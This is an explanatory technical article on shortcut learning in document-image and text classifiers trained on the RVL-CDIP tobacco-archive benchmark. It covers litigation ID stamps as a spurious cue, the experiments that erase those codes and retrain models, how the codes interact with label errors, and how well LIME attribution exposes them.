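# Shortcut learning in document classifiers: logos, stamps and fixed page placement

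## How document classifiers work and what a shortcut is

A document classifier is a program that assigns a scanned or digital page to one type from a fixed list, such as invoice, letter or form. Organizations use classifiers to index archives and make large collections searchable. Most current classifiers are neural networks that learn from example pages, using whatever features separate the types in those examples. Some features, like the salutation that opens a letter, are useful everywhere, while others, like a number that a law firm stamped on the page, are useful only in the archive that supplied the examples. A classifier that relies on these archive-specific features can score very well on its own archive and then fail on pages from elsewhere, a problem researchers call shortcut learning.

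### From page to type

For each type *i* the network computes a number *z*ᵢ, the logit, and a function called softmax turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to one:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

The program then reports the type with the highest probability. Training requires pages that someone has already labeled by type. An algorithm called stochastic gradient descent goes through these pages in small batches and adjusts the network's weights to raise the probability of the labeled type. This procedure doesn't specify which parts of the page the network should use.

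The input to a document classifier depends on the type of model. An image model takes a picture of the page. Harley, Ufkes and Derpanis (2015), in *Evaluation of Deep Convolutional Nets for Document Image Classification and Retrieval*, started from the observation that people can recognize a page as a letter even when its text is too small to read. They trained a convolutional network, which passes the pixels through layers of small filters, to sort pages into 16 types, and it classified 89.8% of test pages correctly. A version given only the bottom 256 of 780 pixel rows still classified 79.4% correctly.

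A text model uses only the words on a page. Optical character recognition (OCR) software first turns the page image into words with coordinates, and the text model discards the coordinates. The usual example is BERT, a language model trained to fill in hidden words in large amounts of text. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) gave BERT the first 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each page and measured an accuracy of 92.3%.

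Multimodal models combine the words with their positions, the page image, or both. LayoutLM (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2019) receives each word with the corner coordinates of the box around it, on a scale from 0 to 1,000, and predicts the document type from a summary token that represents the whole page. In Larson and Leach's test, LayoutLM scored 93.4% without the page image. Their seven image models scored between 88.7% and 92.8% on the same pages, so the three families score similarly on this test.

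### RVL-CDIP and Tobacco3482

All of these percentages refer to one benchmark, RVL-CDIP. Its pages come from internal papers that litigation and settlements forced American tobacco companies to make public. A collection called IIT-CDIP holds about seven million of these documents, and Harley and colleagues sampled 25,000 page images from it for each of 16 types. Three types are correspondence (letters, memos and emails) and five are business paperwork (invoices, budgets, forms, questionnaires and specifications). The rest are scientific reports, scientific publications, news articles, advertisements, presentations, resumes, handwritten pages and file folder covers. Of the 400,000 images, 320,000 are for training, 40,000 for validation (deciding when to stop training and which settings to keep) and 40,000 for testing.

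The images are grayscale scans, mostly of first pages, and the documents date from roughly the 1950s to 2006. During the lawsuits, the parties stamped nearly every page with an ID code, such as a Bates number. These codes alone can be used to predict a document's type with 69% accuracy.

The labels come from tags in the archive. Harley and colleagues warned that many tags were missing or wrong, and published no definitions of the types. *On Evaluation of Document Classification with RVL-CDIP* (Larson, Lim and Leach, 2023) estimated from a sample that 8.1% of the labels were wrong. Larson and Leach later reviewed all 400,000 pages and put the figure at 10.5%, ranging from 1.5% of resumes to 31.3% of letters.

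The review moved 1,166 of the 40,000 test pages to a different type, so a classifier that always named the correct type could score at most 97.1% against the original labels. The best accuracy reported on the benchmark is 98.8%, which a model can reach only by reproducing some of the archive's labeling mistakes.

Tobacco3482 is a smaller set from the same collection, with 3,482 images in ten types of uneven size, from 119 resumes to 620 memos. Researchers commonly train on 800 images, validate on 200 and test on the remaining 2,482, over ten random splits. Its labels are no more reliable. In *Label Errors in the Tobacco3482 Dataset*, Lim, Larson and Leach (2024) found that 11.7% of the images have the wrong label or fit none of the ten types.

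### What counts as a shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) groups decision rules by the data they work on. Some rules fail even on the training data. Others fit the training data but fail on new data of the same kind, which is overfitting. A shortcut works on both kinds of data and fails only on data that differ systematically from the training data, where the intended rule would still work. For a document classifier, a shortcut is a decision rule that works on the training archive and its test set but fails on documents from other sources. A cue is any feature of the page that a model can use to predict the document's type, and it is spurious if its link to the type holds only in one archive.

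In a toy example of a shortcut based on position, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons on images where every star was at the top right or bottom left and every moon was in one of the other two corners. The network did well on new images of this kind. When the shapes appeared in other corners, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned the corners rather than the shapes.

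Overfitting and shortcut learning both produce disappointing results in use, but the model has learned different things. An overfitted classifier has memorized accidental details of individual training pages, which a test set reveals immediately. A classifier that has learned a shortcut relies on a real pattern, such as a stamp that appears on invoices throughout an archive, and that pattern recurs on pages the model has never seen.

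Label leakage is a related problem in which the model gets information about the answer that it will not have in use, for example from a catalog field that a clerk filled in after deciding the type, or from a copy of the test page in the training set. Leakage makes the test score too high even for the archive itself, and accuracy drops on new pages from the same boxes that have no catalog entry and no copy in the training set. With a pure shortcut, the score is correct for that archive, since new pages from the same boxes would carry the stamp too. RVL-CDIP has both problems, since about 35% of its test pages have a duplicate, or a page with the same template, in the training set.

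Nor is every superficial cue spurious. "Dear" near the top of a page is a surface mark, and so are "To" and "From" lines, yet they separate letters from memos in almost any office. What matters is whether the link survives a change of source. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), a paper about choosing algorithms automatically, puts this formally. Split the input *z* into a core part and a spurious part, and let *y* be the quantity to predict. Then:

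- in training, *z*(spurious) and *y* are dependent given *z*(core);
- in deployment, *z*(spurious) and *y* are independent given *z*(core).

The spurious part adds information about the answer only during training. By this definition, a cue is spurious only relative to where the classifier is used. A firm that receives mail from the same five suppliers every month can safely rely on their letterheads until one of them changes its design or a sixth supplier appears. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that researchers have not settled on a single formal definition, but one that refers to deployment suits documents well because that is where shortcuts cause harm.

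### Why the archive's own test set cannot expose it

Test sets are usually made by splitting one collection at random, so a stamp that is correlated with a document type in the training set is correlated with the same type in the test set. In the example of stars and moons, a classifier could label the test images correctly by shape, by location, or by counting white pixels, since the moons are smaller. The test score therefore doesn't show which rule the classifier uses, and a larger test set from the same source would only make the score more precise.

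A second dataset helps only if it has a different origin, and in this field it rarely does. Larson and Leach surveyed 34 papers that report classification results on RVL-CDIP and found that 29 test classification only on data from the tobacco archive. The most common second dataset is Tobacco3482.

An early sign of trouble came in 2015, when Harley and colleagues also used their network to search for similar pages. For one memo, the top seven results were all memos by the same author with the same signature, and for another page, all ten results had the same letterhead. They remarked that the archive might simply contain few letterheads and few memo authors.

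### Two cues in numbers

Suppose half the pages in an archive are invoices and half are letters. The wording of a page indicates the correct type 90% of the time, and a stamp does so 95% of the time. The two cues are independent given the type.

The best possible rule adds up the evidence as log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two types' probabilities. The wording contributes ln(0.90/0.10) = ln 9 = 2.20 toward the type it indicates, and the stamp contributes ln(0.95/0.05) = ln 19 = 2.94. When both indicate the same type, the total is 5.14, which corresponds to a probability of 99.4% for that type. When they conflict, the difference is 0.75 in favor of the type the stamp indicates, which corresponds to a probability of 68%. The best rule therefore always chooses the type the stamp indicates.

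Now take the rule to a new source where the stamp is random, so that it points to the right type half the time.

| Wording | Stamp | Share of pages, archive | Share of pages, new source | Rule's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 85.5% | 45% | right |
| wrong | right | 9.5% | 5% | right |
| right | wrong | 4.5% | 45% | wrong |
| wrong | wrong | 0.5% | 5% | wrong |
| **Accuracy of the rule** | | **95%** | **50%** | |

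A rule that uses only the wording scores 90% in both places. Anyone who picked the rule with the higher score on the archive's test set would therefore pick the one that later fails.

At the new source, the cues agree on half the pages, so the rule's average confidence is about 84%. It is right only half the time, so its confidence gives little indication of its errors. Erasing the stamp does much less harm than randomizing it. If the rule treats a missing stamp as no evidence, it falls back on the wording and scores 90%, a loss of 5 points, compared with 45 when the stamp is randomized. An erasure test, in which a researcher removes a cue and measures the change in accuracy, can therefore show a small loss even if the rule had followed that cue on every page.

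The example is too pessimistic in one respect, because real pages offer more than one legitimate cue. If we add a second wording cue, also right 90% of the time and independent of the others, the two wording cues together contribute 4.39 when they agree. This outweighs the stamp, which now matters only when they disagree. The rule scores 98.1% on the archive and still 90% at the new source. If networks combined evidence in this ideal way, a strong spurious cue would do little damage on any page with plenty of legitimate evidence.

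### Why training may favor the simple cue

Networks probably do not combine evidence in this way. A logo or stamp looks nearly the same each time, and a few weights are enough to detect it, whereas the wording of an invoice varies between issuers. Geirhos and colleagues point to two features of standard training that favor the easy cue. Gradient descent tends toward simple functions, and cross-entropy, the usual training objective, produces little further learning once a network has a simple predictor that works.

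A 2020 experiment by Shah and colleagues showed how extreme shortcut learning can be. Each image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, a 0 with a car or a 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to classify the image. The trained networks relied entirely on the digit, and replacing the photograph did not change their predictions. Neither larger networks nor several standard remedies helped. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisits the experiment and reports traces of the photograph in the strongest components of the trained networks. A cue that is harder to learn may therefore be present in a network without affecting its predictions.

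LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved a result of this kind for a small two-layer network. The inputs are strings of +1 and −1. The true label depends on whether the first two entries differ, so neither entry reveals it alone. The third entry equals the label on all but a small share of examples. The network learns to use the third entry first, and exponentially fast. Once it gets most examples right by a wide margin, those examples barely change the weights, and the true rule stays suppressed. As the strings get longer, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the third entry matches the label and 0% on examples where it doesn't. This happens even when there is enough data for the network to learn the true rule if the third entry were absent.

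The proof requires the share of exceptions to shrink toward zero. For a constant share, like the 5% in the example above, LaBonte and Muthukumar have only preliminary evidence, which suggests that the network eventually learns the true rule without forgetting the spurious one. The training algorithm also matters. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compared plain gradient descent with a newer algorithm, Muon, on images of digits with a spurious pixel added. Gradient descent did better than Muon when the pixel was faint and worse when it was bright.

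More data might seem the obvious cure. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as compression: a network behaves as if it chose the rule with the lowest total cost *L* + *N* × *D*, where *L* is the length of the rule in bits, *N* the number of training examples and *D* the extra bits per example that the rule's errors cost. A longer rule based on wording beats a short one based on a stamp once

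*N* > (*L*(wording) − *L*(stamp)) / (*D*(stamp) − *D*(wording)),

but only if the wording predicts better. In the two-cue example the stamp is both simpler and more accurate, so no number of pages from the same archive would tip the balance toward the wording alone.

Large training sets can make shortcut learning worse. Marty and colleagues tested their theory on images of digits, using two spurious cues. The simple cue was a color, and the complex one was a watermark in the last column of pixels, which a network can use only after memorizing a bank of patterns. As the theory predicts, the trained networks ignored the watermark when data were scarce and used it when data were plentiful. A Bates number seems closer to the watermark than to the color, because its digits are useless until a model has learned which ranges of numbers go with which document type. A training set of 320,000 pages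 may well be enough for that.

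## ID codes stamped on litigation pages

The ID codes that law firms stamped on the pages of RVL-CDIP are the best-measured shortcut in document classification. The short paper *Spurious Cues in RVL-CDIP and Tobacco3482 Document Classification* (Larson, Duwal and colleagues, 2025) examined these codes, and Larson and Leach's 2026 audit extended the work to all 400,000 pages. The audit also covers the benchmark's wrong labels, which *Revising RVL-CDIP* (Larson, Nagy and colleagues, 2026) had quantified separately. Networks trained on wrong labels rely on the codes far more than networks trained on corrected ones.

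### How the codes got onto the pages

In the discovery stage of an American lawsuit, each side can demand documents from the other. The party that hands over the documents usually numbers the pages first so that both sides can cite them. These numbers, called Bates numbers, go up by one from page to page. In the tobacco cases they look like 86462730, 2061002293 or TI1640-0529, and many run vertically along the margin. They don't indicate the type of document, and the people who wrote the letters and invoices never saw them.

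Annotators drew boxes around the ID codes on 11,200 sampled pages. They found 11,102 codes on 10,306 pages, or 92.0% of the sample. In Tobacco3482, 92.8% of pages have a code.

Documents with neighboring ID numbers tend to be of the same type, possibly because of how they were filed. If a company kept its invoices together and the lawyers numbered one file after another, the invoices would get consecutive numbers. Larson and Leach suggest this explanation but cannot confirm it, because the RVL-CDIP release does not record how the documents were collected and numbered.

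The code's position on the page also varies by document type. On handwritten pages, nearly all codes are in a narrow strip at the right edge of the lower half, while on emails they cluster in roughly three regions. A missing code is also informative, since 47% of the sampled resumes have none, compared with at most 19% of any other type.

On handwritten pages, 99.9% of the codes begin with 5, but so do 51.3% of those on resumes and 44.1% of those on letters. The 16 document types are equally large, so by Larson and Leach's figures, a code starting with 5 comes from a handwritten page only about three times in ten. They therefore go too far in concluding that the first digit is nearly enough to identify a handwritten page. The digit is much better at ruling that type out, since a code that starts with anything else is almost never on a handwritten page.

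### A classifier that sees only the codes

Larson and Leach trained a classifier using only 330 features of the ID codes. They used XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier trees. The classifier labeled 69.2% of the test pages correctly, compared with 6.25% for guessing.

Some features describe the stamp's position, size and orientation, and others are based on its code. The classifier receives the mix of document types among training pages whose codes start with the same few characters. It also receives the types of the five training pages whose codes have the same pattern of digits and letters and are closest in value. If those five pages are all specifications, the page is probably a specification too. For training pages, Larson and Leach computed the code-based features from other parts of the training set, so that no page's own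 label could affect its features.

Accuracy rose as they added groups of features:

| Features available to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Position, size and number of codes | 42.0% |
| + length and character counts | 44.9% |
| + format and first one to five characters | 58.4% |
| + types of the pages with the nearest numbers | 66.5% |
| + second code on the page, and how well OCR read the codes | 69.2% |
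| + a small convolutional network that sees a picture of the code | 69.9% |

A code therefore contains two cues. The stamp's place and shape are easy to detect and give 44.9% on their own. The digits add more than 20 points, but only for a model that can read them.

A classifier given only the codes correctly identifies 95.9% of emails, 94.0% of handwritten pages and 91.1% of resumes, but only 37.3% of memos and 36.4% of letters. In an earlier version of the experiment, which separated two types at a time, the classifier told emails from budgets with 97% accuracy. On Tobacco3482, which has ten types and only 2,611 training pages, the code-only classifier scored 56.5%, compared with 17.8% by chance.

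Larson and Leach checked whether detecting or transcribing the codes had introduced the signal. The original release names its image files after the Bates numbers, so they applied the content features to the file names alone, with no pixels or OCR, and obtained 68.8% accuracy. The numbering itself is therefore linked to document type. Part of the accuracy comes from near-duplicates and from pages of one document that ended up in different splits, since these often have neighboring numbers.

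In the normal benchmark setup, models never see the file names, so they can get this information only from the stamps. The code-only classifier cannot show whether they do.

### Detecting and erasing the codes

To answer this question, Larson and Leach had to remove the codes from the whole benchmark. They trained YOLOv8, a network that finds objects in images, on 8,000 annotated pages to detect the codes. On pages not used in training, 97.5% of the regions it marked were codes, and it found 96.8% of all codes. It worked nearly as well on Tobacco3482 without being trained on that dataset.

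Across RVL-CDIP, the detector marked 446,332 regions on 91% of the pages. Larson and Leach filled each region with white pixels and deleted the codes from the OCR text. This procedure misses about 3% of the codes, and on a gray or speckled scan the white rectangle still shows where a code was. In the same audit, they covered personal data such as Social Security numbers with paper texture sampled from nearby, but they did not do this for the codes.

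A model could therefore still use the rectangle's position and size, which are informative in themselves, so Larson and Leach regard the measured losses as lower bounds on what the codes contribute.

### What each kind of model loses

For the erasure test, Larson and Leach took models trained on ordinary pages with codes and tested them on the same 40,000 pages with and without the codes. They also trained new copies on pages without codes. The table gives selected models' accuracy, measured against the original labels. Results for the neural networks that Larson and Leach trained themselves are averages over three runs.

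| Model | Input | Codes present | Codes erased at test only | Trained and tested without codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | image | 89.3% | 84.9% | 88.5% |
| ResNeXt-50 | image | 91.3% | 88.2% | 90.6% |
| DiT | image | 92.8% | 89.4% | 92.2% |
| BERT | text | 92.3% | 90.9% | 91.4% |
| RoBERTa | text | 92.5% | 90.7% | 91.6% |
| LayoutLM | text and positions | 93.4% | 91.9% | 92.6% |
| LayoutLMv3 | text, positions and image | 94.8% | 92.7% | 94.4% |
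| Linear classifier on word counts | text | 88.9% | 88.8% | 88.8% |
| DocXClassifier | image | 94.0% | 93.2% | – |
| Donut | image | 95.2% | 84.2% | – |
| SigLIP, zero-shot | image | 56.2% | 58.1% | – |

All seven image models that Larson and Leach trained lost between 3.1 and 4.8 points. These models receive the page shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels, less than a quarter of the scan's usual height. The digits are probably unreadable at that size. If so, the image models mostly use the stamp's place, direction and length, the same features that gave the code-only classifier its first 44.9%.

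Training on RVL-CDIP seems to strengthen the reliance on ID codes. A linear classifier on top of a ResNet-50 network trained only on photographs lost 1.6 points, while the same network lost 3.2 points after training on RVL-CDIP.

Text models lost fewer points, 1.4 for BERT and 1.8 for RoBERTa, a variant of BERT. One reason may be that their input often lacks the code. OCR of the full page captured it on only 42% of pages, because many codes are rotated or stamped over other print. The linear classifier on word counts lost 0.1 points. It has a feature for a word only if the word occurs on at least two training pages, and a Bates number rarely does. BERT splits a long number into pieces, so it can learn that certain prefixes go with certain document types.

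A better OCR engine could make the shortcut stronger by reading more of the codes. Larson and Leach found that models are several points more accurate with text from Amazon's Textract than from the open-source engine Tesseract. The gap for the linear classifier is 9.1 points whether or not the pages have codes, so the codes explain none of it. The codes could explain at most about a third of the gap for BERT, RoBERTa and LayoutLM, though nobody retrained these models on Tesseract text without codes.

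Donut, a network that reads the page image and generates its answer as text, lost by far the most accuracy without the ID codes. Larson and Leach tested the version its developers had published, and its error rate rose 11 points, from 4.8% to 15.8%. DocXClassifier, another published image model, lost less than one point of accuracy. Donut scored about one point higher than DocXClassifier on the ordinary test set but nine points lower without the codes.

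Larson and Leach don't explain why Donut is so sensitive. It may be able to read the digits that the smaller image models cannot, or the white rectangles may disturb it in some other way. A Donut model trained on pages without the codes could help decide between the two, but they did not retrain it because of the computation required.

### Are the pages harder without their codes?

Accuracy might fall even if a model used no shortcut, because erasing part of a page could make it harder for anyone to classify. Larson and Leach therefore ran the same test on zero-shot models, which choose among the names of the 16 types without training on the benchmark and so cannot have learned which codes go with which type.

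Four of these models (CLIP, ALIGN, SigLIP and SigLIP 2) compare the page image with a short caption for each document type. The fifth, Jev, a commercial model that picks one option from a list, read the OCR text instead. All five were 0.3 to 1.8 points more accurate without the codes.

This is good evidence, but the five models classify only 44% to 67% of the test pages correctly even with the codes present. A trained model that gets more than 90% right may use finer legitimate details, and erasing the codes could damage some of these without affecting a weaker model.

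When Jev received the page image instead of the text, erasing the ID codes lowered its accuracy by 0.6 points. The whole loss came from file folder covers, where accuracy fell from 79.9% to 69.4%. On the other 15 types together, it changed by less than 0.1 points. A folder cover often has little on it besides the code, so erasing the code leaves an almost blank page. Jev classified 314 covers correctly only when the code was there, and the code typically made up 9.8% of the dark pixels on these covers. Without it, Jev mostly classified them as scientific publications or handwritten pages.

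The trained image models show the reverse pattern. Their accuracy changed by at most half a point on folder covers but fell by 3.3 to 5.2 points on the other 15 document types, so blank-looking covers cannot explain their losses.

### Retraining without the codes

Image models trained and tested on pages without the codes score only 0.5 to 1.0 points below those trained and tested on pages with them. Retraining without the codes thus recovers about four fifths of the points lost in the erasure test.

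The comparison shows that a model's reliance on a cue can far exceed the cue's usefulness. An image model gained at most one point from training with the codes, yet the same architecture lost three to five points when they were removed after training. Most of the affected pages evidently have other features that identify their type, and networks trained with the codes learned to use those features less well than networks trained without them.

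BERT recovers only 0.5 of the 1.4 points of accuracy it lost, and RoBERTa and LayoutLM recover about half of their losses, although Larson and Leach write that most of the loss is recovered. LayoutLMv3 behaves like the image models and ends up 0.3 points below its original accuracy.

The retrained models may not be completely free of the codes' influence. The white rectangles that replaced the codes are on their training pages too, and a network can learn that a rectangle at the lower right edge goes with handwriting. DiT, LayoutLM and LayoutLMv3 were also pretrained on IIT-CDIP, the larger collection behind the benchmark, which contains the test pages with their codes. Nobody has measured how much this matters. Retraining without codes also brings image models no consistent gain on documents from other sources.

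The codes affect accuracy and also raise the confidence of models trained on pages that carry them. Larson and Leach compared the models' confidence on RVL-CDIP test pages with their confidence on 2,915 pages that belong to none of the 16 types. They measured AUC, the probability that a random test page gets a higher confidence score than a random outside page. Erasing the codes from the test pages lowered AUC by 2.3 to 8.1 percentage points for image models trained on pages with codes and the original labels. For the same architectures trained without codes, AUC changed by less than one point in either direction.

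### Codes and wrong labels

Erasing the ID codes lowered accuracy most on pages without a reliable label. The review of RVL-CDIP's labels had found 3,553 such pages in the test set, which fit none of the document types, fit several, or left the reviewers unsure. Image models lost 11.6 to 18.3 points of accuracy on these pages and 2.2 to 3.6 points on the other 36,446. BERT, RoBERTa, LayoutLM and LayoutLMv3 lost 7.8 to 8.6 points on the doubtful pages and 0.8 to 1.4 on the rest.

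The content of the doubtful pages doesn't support their original labels, so a model with high accuracy on them must be getting the labels from something else. One such source is the ID code, which indicates where the page was in the archive. That position is correlated with the label even when the label is wrong. The people who tagged the archive may have labeled some documents in batches, which would produce this pattern, but there is no direct evidence of it.

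Larson and Leach say that most of the effect of the codes falls on these doubtful pages. That is right for the loss per page, which is about five times as high there for image models. It is not right for the total, since the doubtful pages are only 8.9% of the test set:

total loss = 0.089 × (loss on doubtful pages) + 0.911 × (loss on the rest)

For image models, the doubtful pages account for 1.0 points of the loss and the rest for 2.0 at the low end of both ranges, or 1.6 and 3.3 at the high end. Roughly a third of the total loss comes from the doubtful pages, and the highest share the published figures allow is still below half. Image models therefore clearly use the codes on many ordinary, correctly labeled pages too. For the text and multimodal models, the doubtful pages account for between about a third and a half of the loss.

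Retraining gives a stronger sign that the codes and labels are connected. Larson and Leach trained the same architectures on corrected labels, left the codes on the training pages, and again erased the codes at test time.

| Models | Loss when trained on original labels | Loss when trained on corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| Seven image models | 3.1 to 4.8 points | 0.5 to 1.5 points |
| BERT and RoBERTa | 1.4 and 1.8 | 0.3 and 0.4 |
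| LayoutLM | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| LayoutLMv3 | 2.1 | 0.1 |

The second column excludes the doubtful test pages, which accounts for some of the improvement. But image models trained on the original labels still lost 2.2 to 3.6 points when tested without those pages, so most of the change seems to come from the training labels.

Mislabeled pages may lead the network to rely on the stamp. On such a page, the wording and layout indicate one type but the label gives another, so the error stays large as long as the network relies on the content. Gradient descent keeps adjusting the weights toward anything that predicts the label, and the stamp does. When the labels are correct, the content is usually enough to predict them, so using the stamp reduces the error much less.

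Correcting the labels is therefore a surprisingly effective remedy for this shortcut, even though it leaves the codes on the pages. With correct labels, removing the codes from both training and testing changes accuracy by at most 0.4 points on test pages that have no near-duplicate in the training set. With the original labels, removing the codes lowers accuracy by up to a point on the full test set. Someone who measured the two problems separately and added the results would overestimate how much removing the codes lowers accuracy.

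### Could the white rectangles themselves cause the loss?

Networks can perform worse when an image is changed in unfamiliar ways, and a white rectangle is one such change. Larson and Leach don't report the obvious control, which would be to erase a rectangle of the same size away from the code on each page and measure how much accuracy falls.

In the closest related experiment, Larson and Leach covered personal data on 445 resumes with white boxes and compared DiT's predictions before and after. None of the predicted document types changed, and the model's confidence changed by 0.0022 on average. In the most extreme case across all the covering methods they tried, confidence fell by about 0.30 on a page with about 3% of its area covered. Pagel and colleagues had earlier found that black boxes on RVL-CDIP pages lowered accuracy. Larson and Leach attribute that drop to larger or less precisely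 placed boxes.

The resume experiment is only partly reassuring because it used one model and one type of document, the type with the fewest label errors. A small disturbance is most likely to change a prediction when the model is nearly undecided, which is probably true of few resumes. For the same reason, the concentration of losses on pages with doubtful labels is weaker evidence for the shortcut explanation than it might seem. A model is most likely to be undecided on those pages, so any disturbance would do more damage there.

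The models trained on corrected labels provide a better check on whether the white rectangles themselves caused the losses, although Larson and Leach do not use them for this purpose. These models have the same architectures as the others and were tested on pages with the same rectangles. The image models lost only 0.5 to 1.5 points, and LayoutLMv3 lost 0.1. If the rectangles alone caused losses of three points or more, these models should have lost that much too. The rectangles can therefore explain only a minor part of the original losses, unless wrong labels also make a network more fragile in general. This check isn't available for Donut, so its 11-point loss is less certain evidence of shortcut learning than the smaller losses of the other models.

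Swapping codes between pages would be a harder test. In the two-cue example in the first section, randomizing the stamp reduced performance far more than erasing it did. Most offices receive pages without litigation stamps, which is like erasure, but a law firm working on a different lawsuit would have many pages with stamps whose numbers and positions mean something else, which is like swapping. The losses Larson and Leach reported apply to most offices and probably understate the losses at such a firm.

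### Other marks left by the archive

People and machines also add fax headers and "received" stamps to pages regardless of document type, but Larson and Leach did not measure the effect of these marks.

Larson and Leach found one other mark of this kind. Some images in RVL-CDIP are placeholders stating that the image is not available online and that the material is in a depository in Minnesota. The phrase "image not available" occurs on 494 pages, 375 of which are labeled "advertisement". The test set contains 54 of these pages, 11 of which have some other label. They trained 45 classifiers on the original labels, and every one classified all 54 pages as advertisements.

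## How explanation methods reveal or hide the ID codes

An erasure test works only for a cue that someone already suspects. Larson and Leach could erase the ID codes because they already knew about them. Attribution methods score each part of the page by its contribution to a single prediction, so in principle they can reveal a shortcut nobody was looking for. Whether they reveal the ID codes depends heavily on how they divide the page.

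### How LIME scores a page

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) is one of the most widely used attribution methods. It needs only a classifier's inputs and outputs, so it works with any model. Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, applied it to scanned pages as follows:

1. Cut the page image into *d* regions.
2. Keep or hide each region at random, with equal chances, and paint the hidden ones black.
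3. Run the classifier on the altered page and record *p*, the probability it gives to the type in question.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 between 100 and 8,000 times.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts *p* from the list of visible regions.

With *z*ᵢ = 1 for a visible region and 0 for a hidden one, the linear model is

*g*(*z*) = *b*₀ + Σᵢ *b*ᵢ*z*ᵢ

The fit minimizes the sum of π(*z*) × (*g*(*z*) − *p*)² over the altered pages. The weight π(*z*) is exp(−√*h*) for a page with *h* hidden regions, so pages with fewer hidden regions count more. Each coefficient *b*ᵢ estimates how much region *i* raises the probability when visible, and the regions are ranked by these coefficients.

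Suppose the two-cue classifier from the first section is given a page with the wording in one region and the stamp in another, both indicating an invoice. The probability of "invoice" is 99.4% with both regions visible, 90% with only the wording, 95% with only the stamp and 50% with neither. If all four versions count equally, the stamp's coefficient is its average effect with and without the wording, (0.094 + 0.45) / 2 = 0.27. The wording's coefficient, calculated the same way, is (0.044 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.22.

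When a page has many regions, the explanation is less local than the name suggests. With 100 regions, nearly every altered page has between 35 and 65 of them blacked out. A page with 45 black regions gets only about twice the weight of one with 55, and no page in the sample looks much like the original. The coefficients therefore describe how the classifier behaves on pages that are roughly half blacked out.

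### Regions designed for photographs

LIME for images usually makes its regions with SLIC or Quickshift, two algorithms that group nearby pixels of similar color. In a photograph, a change of color often marks the edge of an object, so a region may coincide with a wheel or a face. A scanned page is mostly dark marks on light paper, so color does little to show which marks belong together. The algorithms cut through words and join pieces of text to the surrounding paper.

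This can hide a small ID code in two ways. If a region contains the code and a patch of margin, covering it puts a black block on the page that is much larger than the code, so the coefficient combines the effects of losing the code and adding the block. If the code extends over three regions, all three are covered in only one of eight altered pages. In the rest, the visible part of the code may be enough for the classifier, in which case no single region gets a high coefficient.

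Dividing the page into smaller regions helps less than one might expect. If SLIC divides an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 70 equal regions, each is about 27 pixels wide and high. A line of stamped digits in that image is only three or four pixels high, so each region is still much taller than the line.

Telnoff and colleagues compared SLIC and Quickshift with regions based on OCR, where each box that the OCR software draws around a piece of text is one region. They trained a ResNet-50 on the whole RVL-CDIP training set and explained its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms, three types that it often confuses. Four scores measure the quality of the explanations:

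- Consistency is the average rank correlation between repeated runs on the same page. It is 1 if every run ranks the regions identically.
- *R*² is the share of the variation in the classifier's output that the linear model reproduces.
- Insertion starts from a masked page, restores the regions from the highest-ranked to the lowest, and averages the classifier's confidence along the way. Higher is better.
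- Deletion starts from the full page and hides the regions in the same order. Lower is better.

| Regions | Consistency | *R*² | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| OCR boxes | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| 4×4 grid | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| OCR boxes + rest of page as one region | 0.875 | 0.571 | 0.179 | 0.359 |
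| OCR boxes + 10×10 grid | 0.763 | 0.244 | 0.389 | 0.084 |

The running text of the paper gives the 4×4 grid's deletion score as 0.389, but its table has 0.126.

Telnoff and colleagues conclude that regions aligned with the document's structure give better explanations. OCR boxes alone have the best insertion and deletion scores, but the other rows suggest that the improvement comes from having fewer regions. The most consistent regions are the 16 squares of a plain grid, which ignores the text, and 16 coefficients are easier to estimate than a hundred. However, a square that covers a sixteenth of the page is far too large to isolate a code.

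The scores also depend on how the background is treated. With OCR boxes alone, the page area between the boxes belongs to no region and apparently always stays visible. Adding the rest of the page as a single region makes both insertion and deletion scores worse than SLIC's. Dividing the background with a 10×10 grid instead makes all four scores nearly the same as SLIC's. Much of the advantage of OCR boxes may therefore come from having few regions and keeping the background visible.

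### The rank of the code on 60 pages

The best evidence for OCR boxes comes from Telnoff and colleagues, who checked the rank of the ID code on 60 pages. With OCR boxes, the code was the highest-ranked region on 15 of them. With SLIC, it was among the top five regions on only 5 of those 15 pages. On the other 10, its average rank was about 39, and the worst was 71. An analyst who looked at the ten highest-scoring SLIC regions would have missed the code on most of these pages.

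The sample has only 60 pages. If they were chosen at random, the true share of pages where the code ranks first could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 37%. The comparison also includes only pages where OCR boxes ranked the code first. Telnoff and colleagues don't report how often SLIC ranked the code high when OCR boxes did not, so the count may overstate the difference between the two methods.

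OCR boxes can also hide a code. If the OCR software doesn't find a code, the code has no box and therefore no LIME coefficient, so the count of 15 pages may be too low. Full-page OCR missed many codes in Larson and Leach's audit, although Telnoff and colleagues used a different OCR engine, and for LIME the engine only has to locate a code, not read it correctly.

### The claim that codes affect 25 to 50% of predictions

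Telnoff and colleagues cite earlier work as showing that classifiers' reliance on ID numbers affects 25 to 50% of predictions. The figure comes from *The Reality of High Performing Deep Learning Models* by Saifullah, Agne and colleagues (2024), where it is not limited to ID numbers. They altered pages to find out which features the predictions depended on. On RVL-CDIP, 25 to 50% of predictions depended strongly on "seemingly irrelevant features", and up to 60% did for some document types.

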